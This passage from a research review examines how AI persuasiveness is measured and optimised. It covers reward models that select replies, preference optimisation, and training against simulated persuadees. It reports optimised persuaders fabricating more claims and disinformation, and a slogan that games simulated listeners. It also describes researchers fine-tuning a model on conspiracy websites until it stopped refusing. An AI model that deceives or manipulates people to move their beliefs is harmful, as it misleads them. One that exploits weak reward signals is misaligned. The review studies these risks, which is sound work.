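Changes in belief only partly matched changes in action. The effects on belief were by far the largest in finance, where the model also persuaded more people to stake their bonus but did not clearly increase requests for an adviser. In policy, the effects on belief were smaller, but petition signing clearly rose. In health, explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did but had no clear effect on either action. These are group averages, so they do not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who acted. The staked bonus is also a loose measure of persuasion, because participants staked it on their own final choice of investments and could do so without having moved towards the fund that the model promoted.

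The comparison group explains some of the pattern. In health, 58% of eligible participants strengthened their belief after seeing the cards alone, compared with 17% in finance. The health cards were presented as reviews by focus groups, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. An odds ratio of 0.73 means that the model strengthened fewer people's beliefs than a good set of cards did, not that it made people less convinced. Because the study had no untreated group, it can't show how much the model or the cards changed people's beliefs overall.

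Results also differed by country. Participants in the Indian sample were more likely to take the offered actions in policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less in both. That comparison pools all three conditions, so it may reflect how readily people in each sample accept an offer more than the model's influence on them.

### Studies that measure different things

If one team's measures disagree this much, combining results from several teams is harder still. A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues of seven experiments with 17,422 participants found no detectable average difference between language models and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, using Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). But chance sampling could not explain about 76% of the variation among the estimates, so an average near zero does not mean that models and people were about equal in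 each study.

The experiments measured different outcomes, which may explain some of this. One measured how often quiz takers followed the persuader's advice, another measured support for a policy on a 101-point scale, and another had people rate how effective a vaccination message seemed. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) notes that ratings of a message's effectiveness rarely correlate with its actual effect, and criticises OpenAI for relying on such ratings in a risk assessment.

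The experiments also used different models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some used single messages while others used conversations. No single characteristic explained the variation. Model, conversation design and subject together accounted for 82% of the variance between studies, but with only 12 estimates, a combination of characteristics can fit well by chance. The search ended in May 2025, before the contest in which AI beat every group of human persuaders.

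### Fading

In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained after one month for conversations on a fixed set of ten issues, and 42% remained for conversations on a broader set.

Chen and colleagues found an effect that faded more slowly. Their chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition rate at American state colleges. It raised support for immigrants by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points, or 57%, remained after five weeks. A video of a teacher making the same case kept 56% of its effect. The two studies differed in country, issue, model and style of persuasion, so it isn't clear why one effect faded more slowly. Also, only 3,412 of Chen and colleagues' 5,198 original participants completed the follow-up, and they may differ from those who didn't.

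A developer cannot correct for fading by multiplying every immediate score by 0.4, because the right multiplier evidently varies between studies and may well vary between messages too. If it varies between messages, a system trained on immediate scores will learn to prefer messages with large short-term effects, including ones that few people remember a month later.

### Paid participants and ordinary life

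Nearly all of these participants were paid to take part. Chen and colleagues point out that to be persuaded, a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments pay people for their attention, so they measure only acceptance. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos once people were exposed to either. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–$74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, although they thought traditional methods were much easier to expand.

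In the New Haven experiment, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout by an average of 2.4 percentage points, counting the many households the canvassers never reached. Among the people they did reach, the effect was probably about 9 points. A survey experiment on AI persuasion estimates something closer to the effect on people who are reached, but a campaign planning to use the same AI would need to know the average effect on everyone it targets. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed petition experiments and found that the effects of their AI conversations were comparable to those of canvassing and direct messaging, and often larger, though the studies varied a great deal.

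Payment does not fully explain participants' attention. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. But survey participants are a self-selected group, and in everyday life, people with no interest in talking to an AI about politics can easily avoid it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in conditions closer to everyday life. Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled (4,423 people), and they were more politically engaged than voters in general. During the eight weeks of covert persuasion, they received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on the study's platform. The persuasion had little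 effect on their political views. Because participants were paid to use the platform, the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it would be to attract people without payment.

The result is also relevant to the common worry that single-session studies miss effects that build up over time. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that influence can accumulate over repeated exposure and that its strength depends on the user and the setting. That may be right about emotional attachment, which the institute has studied over a month, but eight weeks of contact did not change political opinion much.

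### How noisy are individual answers?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much individual answers vary. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The six conditions varied whether the model used manipulative tactics, whether it had a harmful or benign hidden aim, and whether it knew personal details about the participant. Participants rated a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

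Participants' answers moved by an average of about 16 points in one direction or the other, but the median change was close to zero because many people moved up and many moved down. The standard deviation was about 22 points. Some of this variation reflects real differences in how people responded, but some must be ordinary inconsistency, since the same person could read a vague statement, like the one about overwork, in two ways on the same afternoon.

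Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score the conversations using prompts from four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Almost none of the scores correlated with the size of the belief change, and the highest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.137. They conclude that detecting manipulative language and predicting its effect are different tasks. That seems right, but random variation in the answers would also lower the correlation, no matter how good the detector was.

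Language models did better when asked to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation and the first rating. The changes they predicted correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Part of that correlation could come from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise. Even the best model's typical error was about 20 points, only slightly smaller than the 22-point spread in the actual changes.

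### How many people does a comparison need?

The usual formula for comparing two averages shows what this noise costs. To detect a difference of d points between two groups, a researcher needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 2 points, n is 2,450.

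A study needs fewer people if it uses each person's first answer. If the first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance (0.8²), and the required n falls to about 880. Subtracting the first answer from the second instead requires about 980. If the changes varied as much as those in Shen and colleagues' data, n would be about 1,900.

The formula squares the difference, so large effects need far fewer people. Detecting a 10-point effect takes 98 people per group without any adjustment. Researchers therefore need only a fairly small sample to establish that an AI system persuades people. They need a much larger one to tell which of two good persuaders is better, a comparison developers have to make repeatedly when improving a system. Two points is a realistic difference to look for, because Hackenburg and colleagues gained roughly that much on open-weight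 models by using a reward model to choose replies.

### Learning from single conversations

Suppose one reply is 2 points more persuasive than another on average, and a developer tests each on a different person. After adjusting for people's first answers, the remaining standard deviation is 15 points for each person's score and about 21 for the difference between the two scores. The better reply will score higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

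Repeating the test a few times doesn't help much to tell persuaders apart. The 56 elite debaters in the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues held about 18 conversations each, and the researchers detected no difference in skill among them using a statistical model. Across all the groups of human persuaders, they estimated that the typical difference in skill within a group was 0.7 points. With 15 points of noise per conversation, an average over 18 conversations is still uncertain by about 3.5 points, so a ranking of the debaters would have mostly reflected luck.

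For the same reason, it is risky to pick out the most successful conversations and train a system to imitate them. A conversation in which someone moved 40 points may have contained an excellent argument, but it is more likely that the person was easy to move or answered carelessly the first time. Training can still work if it combines weak evidence from thousands of conversations, because the random errors then largely cancel. (Sales and other advertising outcomes can be noisier still.)

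Combining conversations does not reduce errors that all run in the same direction. If one style of reply moves people's answers by a point because they are being polite, and another moves them by a point because they changed their minds, the two will look the same in the data, however much of it there is. Asking again a month later would help to separate them but would require more people. If 40% of a 2-point difference remains by then, the researcher has to detect a difference of 0.8 points, which takes about 5,500 people per group instead of 880. Even more would be needed if people's first answers predict their last ones less well after a month than after ten minutes.

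## How is people's reported belief change made into a reward?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used tens of thousands of noisy survey answers to build a reward model that scores individual replies. They tested the model by using it to choose an AI system's replies to new participants.

### From one survey answer to many training examples

Each participant's opinion was the average of three answers on 0-to-100 scales: support for a policy, agreement that it would have good consequences, and agreement that it would be a bad idea (reverse-scored). The reward model's 56,283 conversations came from the first experiment, and each had one outcome, recorded at the end.

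A system choosing its next message needs a score for that message, but the survey gives only one number for the whole conversation. The researchers therefore made a separate training example from each opening portion of a conversation: the first exchange, the first two, the first three, and so on. They trained GPT-4o to predict the conversation's final outcome from each example. A conversation of seven exchanges that moved someone from 45 to 57 would supply seven examples, all with the same outcome, a rise of 12 points.

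A single conversation cannot show which of its messages did the persuading, but comparing many conversations can. Suppose that conversations about health policy tend to end with larger shifts when the second message cites hospital waiting times. The model's prediction will then rise whenever such a message appears. If h is the dialogue so far and a is a possible next reply, the reward model estimates

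R(h, a) = average(final change in opinion, given h and a)

The difference between the scores of two replies is an estimate of how much the choice between them matters to the final answer.

This method can give a message credit for the effect of the messages that usually follow it. In the first experiment, most of the persuading models had one of eight randomly assigned prompts, one of which asked for facts and evidence. A message full of figures would often have come from a model with that prompt, and more messages like it would have followed. The reward model may therefore overrate the first such message. Liu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by questioning their simulated persuadee after every reply, but questioning a human participant that often would change the conversation.

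Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict what the person would write next, whether they had given the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These extra tasks were added to prevent overfitting, and the main task was still to predict the change in opinion.

### Choosing among a dozen replies

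The reward model chose from 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second experiment and from 20 in the third. This best-of-n sampling does not change the persuader's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Selection is limited to replies the persuader already writes. A reply it writes once in a thousand attempts will be among 12 candidates about 1.2% of the time, however persuasive it is. Reinforcement learning with the same reward updates the persuader's weights, so it could make that reply the usual one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six when a persuader was trained to shift a simulated juror's beliefs.

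A rough formula shows what determines the gain from selection. Suppose the true effects of the candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores correlate with those effects at r. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 candidates then improves on a random choice by an average of

1.63 × r × σ

When σ is 1 point and r is 0.5, the gain is about 0.8 points for one reply. Raising the number of candidates from 12 to 20 increases the factor of 1.63 to 1.87, so the gain grows by only 15%. If the candidates vary half as much, the gain is also halved.

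### How much more persuasive the models became

The main test used two sizes of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and four versions of each. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 20,000 people to talk with one of these versions. The table gives the effect of each version in percentage points, relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political. The analysis counts people who dropped out as not having changed their minds.

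| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No training for persuasion | 5.72 | 7.42 |
| Reward model chooses replies | 8.57 | 9.45 |
| Trained to imitate successful conversations | 6.47 | 7.56 |
| Both | 8.76 | 9.60 |

In the main analysis, the reward model added 2.32 points across the two sizes (95% confidence interval 1.89–2.75) to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. This figure comes from new participants' answers, not the reward model's predictions, so overfitting cannot have inflated it.

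Selection made the 8-billion-parameter model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.28 points in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems in this way. That may be right, but the method also relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was trained on 56,283 conversations and scored every candidate the small model wrote. The researchers did not test whether a small open-weight model could do the scoring as well.

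The gain was much smaller for models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. For these models, the reward model made no detectable difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points, with an interval from −1.05 to 0.88) and added 0.80 points in the third (0.33 to 1.26). The two results are compatible, since the interval from the second experiment includes 0.80 and the third had over four times as many people in these conditions. The weighted average gain is 0.63 points, on top of an effect of 9.8 points.

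Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' training makes a model's replies more consistent, so the reward model has less to choose between (a smaller σ in the formula). It's also possible that r is smaller, because the reward model may be worse at ranking replies that are all fairly good. The size of the gain isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The researchers think their method understates what a reward model could do. All the candidates for a given reply came from the same prompt, which limited their variety. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than a bare instruction to be persuasive, so candidates from several prompts would probably have differed more. But a developer could get some of the extra gain without a reward model, by using the best prompt from the start.

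Giving the models information about the person added little. In about half the conversations used for the reward model, its input included the person's initial attitude, their reasons for it and details such as age and political party. The average benefit across all the personalisation methods the researchers tried, including this one, was 0.43 points. If different people had needed very different arguments, a reward model with this information should have done better.

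A developer's ordinary training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than a reward for persuasion does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to show what caused the difference.

### Why imitating successful conversations added so little

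Hackenburg and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to reproduce a set of example texts. They first excluded conversations with the weaker persuaders. For the rest, they predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and traits such as age and education. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended furthest above the prediction, and trained the Llama models on 9,270 of them.

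Imitation added 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69, which includes zero. Combining imitation with reply selection was about as persuasive as selection alone.

Noise in individual answers could explain this. Suppose the persuader's choice of words contributes a standard deviation of 2 points to people's final opinions, and everything else the prediction misses contributes 15. The best quarter of conversations will then end about 19 points above the prediction on average, but only about a third of a point of that will be due to the words. A reward model can make better use of the same data because it trains on the failures as well as the successes. It can learn, for instance, that a kind of message common in successful conversations is just as common in unsuccessful ones.

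People seem to have similar trouble learning from past conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, gave 43 elite debaters transcripts of their earlier conversations, marked with how far each had shifted the other person's view. The debaters could also see what the AI would have said at any point. After about eight hours with this tool, they were an estimated 1.0 point more persuasive, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which includes zero.

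### What the reward selected for

The reward model added about one checkable claim (1.15) to each conversation with the Llama models. It also increased how much participants felt they had learned by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. The reward did not directly measure factual content, so the reward model must have learned that replies containing facts tended to come before larger changes of opinion.

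The number of claims probably explains only part of the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight prompts and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 more claims would add 0.35 points, about a seventh of the 2.32 points that the reward model added. Either the first few claims in a conversation matter much more than later ones, or the reward model also selected replies that were better in ways that counting claims doesn't measure.

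The 2026 contest suggests that giving more information makes an AI system more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the system's messages as short and as slow as the debaters' own, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. But the restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, so the drop in claims may not explain the result. There is also some evidence against this explanation, because the coached debaters made 54% more claims than before coaching without becoming detectably more persuasive.

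In the 2025 experiments, the Llama models' accuracy fell by 2.22 percentage points (1.31–3.13) with the reward model, as measured by automated fact-checking. One AI model extracted the factual claims from each conversation, and another, with access to web search, rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The reward model had no detectable effect on accuracy in the developer-trained models, where it also had little effect on persuasion. Imitation, by contrast, raised accuracy by 4.89 points, possibly because many of the imitated conversations came from GPT-4o, which made more accurate claims than the Llama models.

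A reward for belief change might increase false claims because they persuade better, or as a by-product of favouring something else that persuades. A result from Hackenburg and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations. When they instructed the larger Llama model to fabricate, its share of accurate claims was 2.51 points lower than with the usual prompt for facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive (−0.73 points, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28).

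The instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, so this result doesn't show how persuasive a model that lies constantly would be. With the reward model, accuracy fell by a similar amount, 2.2 points. Since the instruction's larger fall added at most about 0.3 points of persuasion, the reward model's fall is very unlikely to have produced its gain in persuasion. The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, more inaccurate claims never went with greater persuasion.

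On this evidence, the falsehoods were mostly a by-product of making more factual claims. A model pushed to make more of them may run out of those it can make accurately and start producing less reliable ones. The results of the 2026 contest are consistent with this. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

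Although the falsehoods are a by-product, they are common in the most persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations in their 2025 data with the highest predicted persuasiveness, given the AI model, prompt, training and personalisation. These conversations had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and their effect was 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each, compared with 5.6 in the average conversation, and 30.0% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. This is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

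The reward also counted belief change only up to the end of the conversation. Part of the effect in the first experiment lasted a month, but the reward model was never trained on the follow-up answers, so it could not learn to give higher scores to replies with lasting effects.

### Preferring a text and being moved by it

Developers often train language models with preference optimisation, which uses pairs of texts, one marked as better than the other. Usually someone has read both texts and said which they prefer, but people don't always prefer the more persuasive text. Someone who is undecided about abolishing the penny might prefer the wittier of two arguments for doing so, even if the duller one, which mentions what a penny costs to make, would be more likely to change their mind.

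To measure how each argument changes beliefs, a researcher has to show the two arguments to different people, because the opinion of someone who has read both reflects both. The comparison then includes differences between the readers, along with the noise in two people's answers. Asking for a preference instead removes the differences between readers, since a single reader judges both arguments.

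In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested preference optimisation on people. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on pairs of claims and arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic.

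The last stage used belief change. The Anthropic data included readers' agreement with a claim before and after they read an argument for it. Dalmiere and colleagues matched arguments for the same claim whose before-and-after changes differed by more than two points, and marked the one with the larger change as the winner. For each pair, let g measure how much more this stage of training has raised the probability of the winner than that of the loser (both in logarithms, relative to the model before the stage began). Training minimised the average of

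(g − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is a constant that the researchers set, and a smaller τ asks for a wider gap. The desired gap is the same for every pair, so an argument that won by three points counted as much as one that won by six. The formula keeps the order of the two belief changes and throws away their size.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of five sources on ten issues, including the penny and statehood for Puerto Rico. All the AI-written texts drew on the reader's personal details. The average change in agreement, on the study's own scale, was:

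| Source of the texts | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments produced a clear gain (p = 0.006), but the further gain from preference optimisation was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.81). Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the data during fine-tuning, since both stages used the same dataset. They also suggest that training a model to favour winning arguments over losing ones may not directly increase the average change in attitude.

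Another possible explanation is how they built the pairs. An argument won if its reader moved further than a different person who read a different argument. Keeping only the large differences would select many unusual readers along with the unusually good arguments. The final stage also used a learning rate at least ten times lower than the fine-tuning before it, so it may not have changed the model much. The researchers chose among training settings by having another AI model judge whether the output was coherent, and did not check whether it was persuasive.

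Preference optimisation could still be useful despite this result, as Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge. The averages and spreads they report give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 for its effect, and the top of that range is about four fifths of the gain from fine-tuning. They did not preregister the study. It is also odd that GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text even with a persuasive prompt and personal details, since a single 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 6 points in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

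Fine-tuning helped in one study and not in the other, but the two studies used it for different things. The Llama models in the 2025 experiments could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade, so imitation had to improve on models that could already persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, and fine-tuning may mainly have taught it to write a focused argument for a given claim. They also didn't select the arguments by how much they had changed people's beliefs, so the fine-tuning that helped did not use belief change as a reward.

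## Can simulated people supply the reward?

Training a persuader takes more conversations than most researchers can afford to hold with people. Han and colleagues trained their persuader, ToMAP, for 200 steps with a batch of 128 at each step, or about 25,600 conversations. Conversations in the 2026 contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes. At that length, people would have spent about 6,000 hours talking to ToMAP, which would have cost about $120,000 at the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed. Han and colleagues instead used a second language model as the persuadee, and a 200-step run took about 22 hours on five graphics processors.

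Each update in reinforcement learning changes how the persuader talks, so the next update needs new conversations. A developer working with people would need them to be available for each new version. A simulated persuadee is always available and can be reset to an earlier point in a conversation. Liu and colleagues ran four conversations from the same starting point for each training scenario and scored each one against the group, so differences between persuadees cancelled out. This isn't possible with a person, who would still remember the first argument when hearing the second.

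There is also an ethical reason to use simulated people, because a persuader in training tries whatever might raise its score, including lies and pressure. Wei and colleagues rewarded a persuader for changing a juror's belief, and it learned to fabricate more claims without being told to. The juror was a language model, so the persuader didn't mislead any real people.

### ToMAP's reward

After each exchange, Han and colleagues ask the simulated persuadee how far it agrees with the claim, on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). They then ask the same about the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. If a is the first answer and b the second, the agreement score is

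S = 0.5 + (a − b) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. The reward for a turn depends on the change in that score, d:

d / (1 − S_before) if d is zero or positive

d / S_before if d is negative

If a persuadee moves from 0.25 to 0.5, it has made a third of the possible increase, so the persuader earns 0.33. If it falls from 0.25 to 0 instead, the persuader earns −1.

Moving someone from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.5 to the reward, but letting them slip back subtracts only 0.33, so a persuader rewarded for the total could accumulate reward from a persuadee who keeps wavering. Han and colleagues found whole conversations hard to optimise, so they reward each turn separately, which avoids this problem. But a question that prepares for a later argument then earns nothing unless it moves the persuadee immediately. Liu and colleagues credited each turn with later rewards as well, and their persuader learned to open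 with questions about the persuadee's concerns in roughly 80% of conversations.

ToMAP's full reward adds four smaller terms:

persuasion + 0.1 × (format + tags + repetition + length)

The format and tag terms reward the persuader for separating its private planning from the argument the persuadee sees. The repetition term penalises an argument if more than 10% of its eight-token sequences also occur in earlier turns (a token is a word or part of one). The length term penalises arguments of more than 200 tokens.

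The repetition penalty is weak. A word-for-word repeat lowers the reward by at most 0.09, while the smallest possible rise in agreement adds at least 0.125, so repetition increases the reward whenever it raises the persuadee's agreement at all. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the persuader's claims are true. The persuader was instructed not to use unverified information, but ignoring that instruction didn't lower its reward.

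Han and colleagues also gave ToMAP two aids. Before arguing, it lists objections the persuadee might hold, and a small separate model estimates how strongly the persuadee holds each one. A 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 raised the agreement of the persuadee used in training by 8.4 points out of 100 before it was trained, 14.7 after reinforcement learning alone, and 19.2 after reinforcement learning with both aids.

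### A small persuader and a fixed listener

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal, and a rational receiver updates its beliefs and then picks the action that suits it best. The sender can gain even though the receiver knows the sender's motives, often by revealing some information and withholding the rest.

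In their version, the sender and receiver are both language models. The receiver chooses one of seven stances, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7), and the sender's reward is the score of that stance minus the score expected from the receiver's prior belief. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the sender on about 2,700 examples, against an 8-billion-parameter Llama receiver that did not change during training. They then tested the sender on two receivers not used in training. The table shows the average gain on the seven-point scale after three rounds for the sender trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of their two training algorithms.

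| Receiver | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training made the sender more persuasive with all three receivers, which suggests that it learned more than one receiver's weaknesses. But the choice of receiver affected the results much more than training did. The untrained sender moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama, so a score from one simulated receiver is a poor measure of how persuasive a system is in general.

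Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts and found that the Llama receiver updated its beliefs in reasonable directions and proportions. This suggests the receiver is plausible, but the reviewers were judging its changes in belief rather than their own. The transcripts also used DeepSeek-R1 as the sender, a much larger model than the one Cheng and You trained.

### Moloch's Bargain

A simulated audience can also choose between texts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play 20 personas, each with a short biography. Some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The personas acted as customers reading sales pitches, voters reading campaign statements, or social media users reading posts about the news. These texts were based on real Amazon product descriptions, biographies of congressional candidates and news articles, with 1,024 of each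 for training and another 1,024 of each for testing.

For every item, the model in training wrote two texts. Each persona commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning:** the model learns to imitate the text that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand.
- **Text feedback:** the model does the same, and also learns to predict the personas' comments.

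Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained and compared with the same model before training. On the social media task, Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of the simulated choices, where 50% would mean no improvement. On the sales task, Llama won 56.3% after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback, while Qwen barely improved (50.1% and 50.5%).

A second model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harmful content. The table gives the share of texts it flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

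| Flagged content | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
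| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
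| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Over the same training, Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57, so even after its rise Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, which El and Zou quote in their summary, comes to about three more sales pitches in 1,024. (The summary pairs it with a gain in sales from the other training method.)

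"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because the check flags only numbers or statistics that the source does not contain. It caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure that the source left out and miss a false claim with no number in it.

El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source, but flagged content still rose in most rows of the table. It isn't clear that the extra falsehoods won the audience over, because Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about half under a method that hardly changed its win rate.

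The harm also depended on who was in the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again beat the untrained ones, usually by more than before. Populist language still rose by an average of 19.3%, and misrepresentation by 18.0%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. On social media, disinformation rose in only one of the four combinations of model and method.

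El and Zou then tested some of the texts on people. For 49 products, they paired the untrained Llama's description with the one it wrote after training on text feedback. Thirty-eight paid participants, who each saw about half the pairs, said which description would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation.

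This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can produce text that people prefer. However, the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, and choices by the same person or about the same product probably weren't. Participants spent no money and had no reason to check whether a description was accurate. El and Zou did not run a human check for elections or social media, so it is unknown whether people would have rewarded the posts with invented numbers.

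### How lifelike are simulated persuadees?

It is easier to simulate a person choosing between two product descriptions than one changing their mind over a conversation. Moore and colleagues tested the harder case with PersuasionTrace, a system in which people report their belief after every message, and compared these reports with those of simulated persuadees.

An ordinary simulated persuadee is a language model instructed to play the part. Moore and colleagues also built one that stores its beliefs as explicit probabilities in a Bayesian network, which links related beliefs. For instance, the belief that social media makes people stupid might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims and identifies which beliefs each one bears on. A fixed rule then adjusts the probabilities, based partly on whether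 this persuadee responds more to logic, emotion or authority. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

GPT-5.4 read 50 conversations of each kind, along with the belief reports, and scored their human-likeness from 0 to 100. Ordinary simulated persuadees scored 64.7, the network 81.3 and real people 80.0. A language model that had the network's structure in its prompt but didn't use the updating rule scored 64.2, so the improvement came from the rule.

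These scores are one language model's judgments of what seems human, so a simulator that scores 16 points higher may not predict anyone's beliefs better. In a second test, Moore and colleagues started each simulator from a real participant's beliefs and measured how far its final beliefs were from those of people with similar starting beliefs. The average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both kinds of ordinary simulator. Using another person's answers as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. The test was small, and on this evidence the network predicts individuals hardly better than the others do.

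One persuader only repeated the sentence "This proposition is true" (or "false", if it was arguing against), followed by the proposition. It moved ordinary simulated persuadees 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did, which is the more worrying result for training. In one case, GPT-5 barely moved the persuadee on whether governments should be able to censor the internet, while the repeated sentence moved it from 3 to 92. The network, by contrast, moved 6.9 points less for the repeated sentence than for GPT-5's arguments.

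When Moore and colleagues ranked this persuader alongside five leading language models, it came second with the ordinary simulator, first with the one that was given the network's structure, and last with the network itself. A persuader trained against either of the first two could learn that slogans work better than reasons. They did not test the slogan on people in this comparison, but it would be surprising if people found it more convincing than an argument.

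Simulated people can also be harder to persuade than real ones. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 and human persuaders both persuaded real people with methods that would have failed on a perfectly rational simulated target. They mostly volunteered information and seldom asked what the other person knew or wanted. Training against the rational target would have penalised an approach that worked on people.

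### Why a reply and a stated belief can differ

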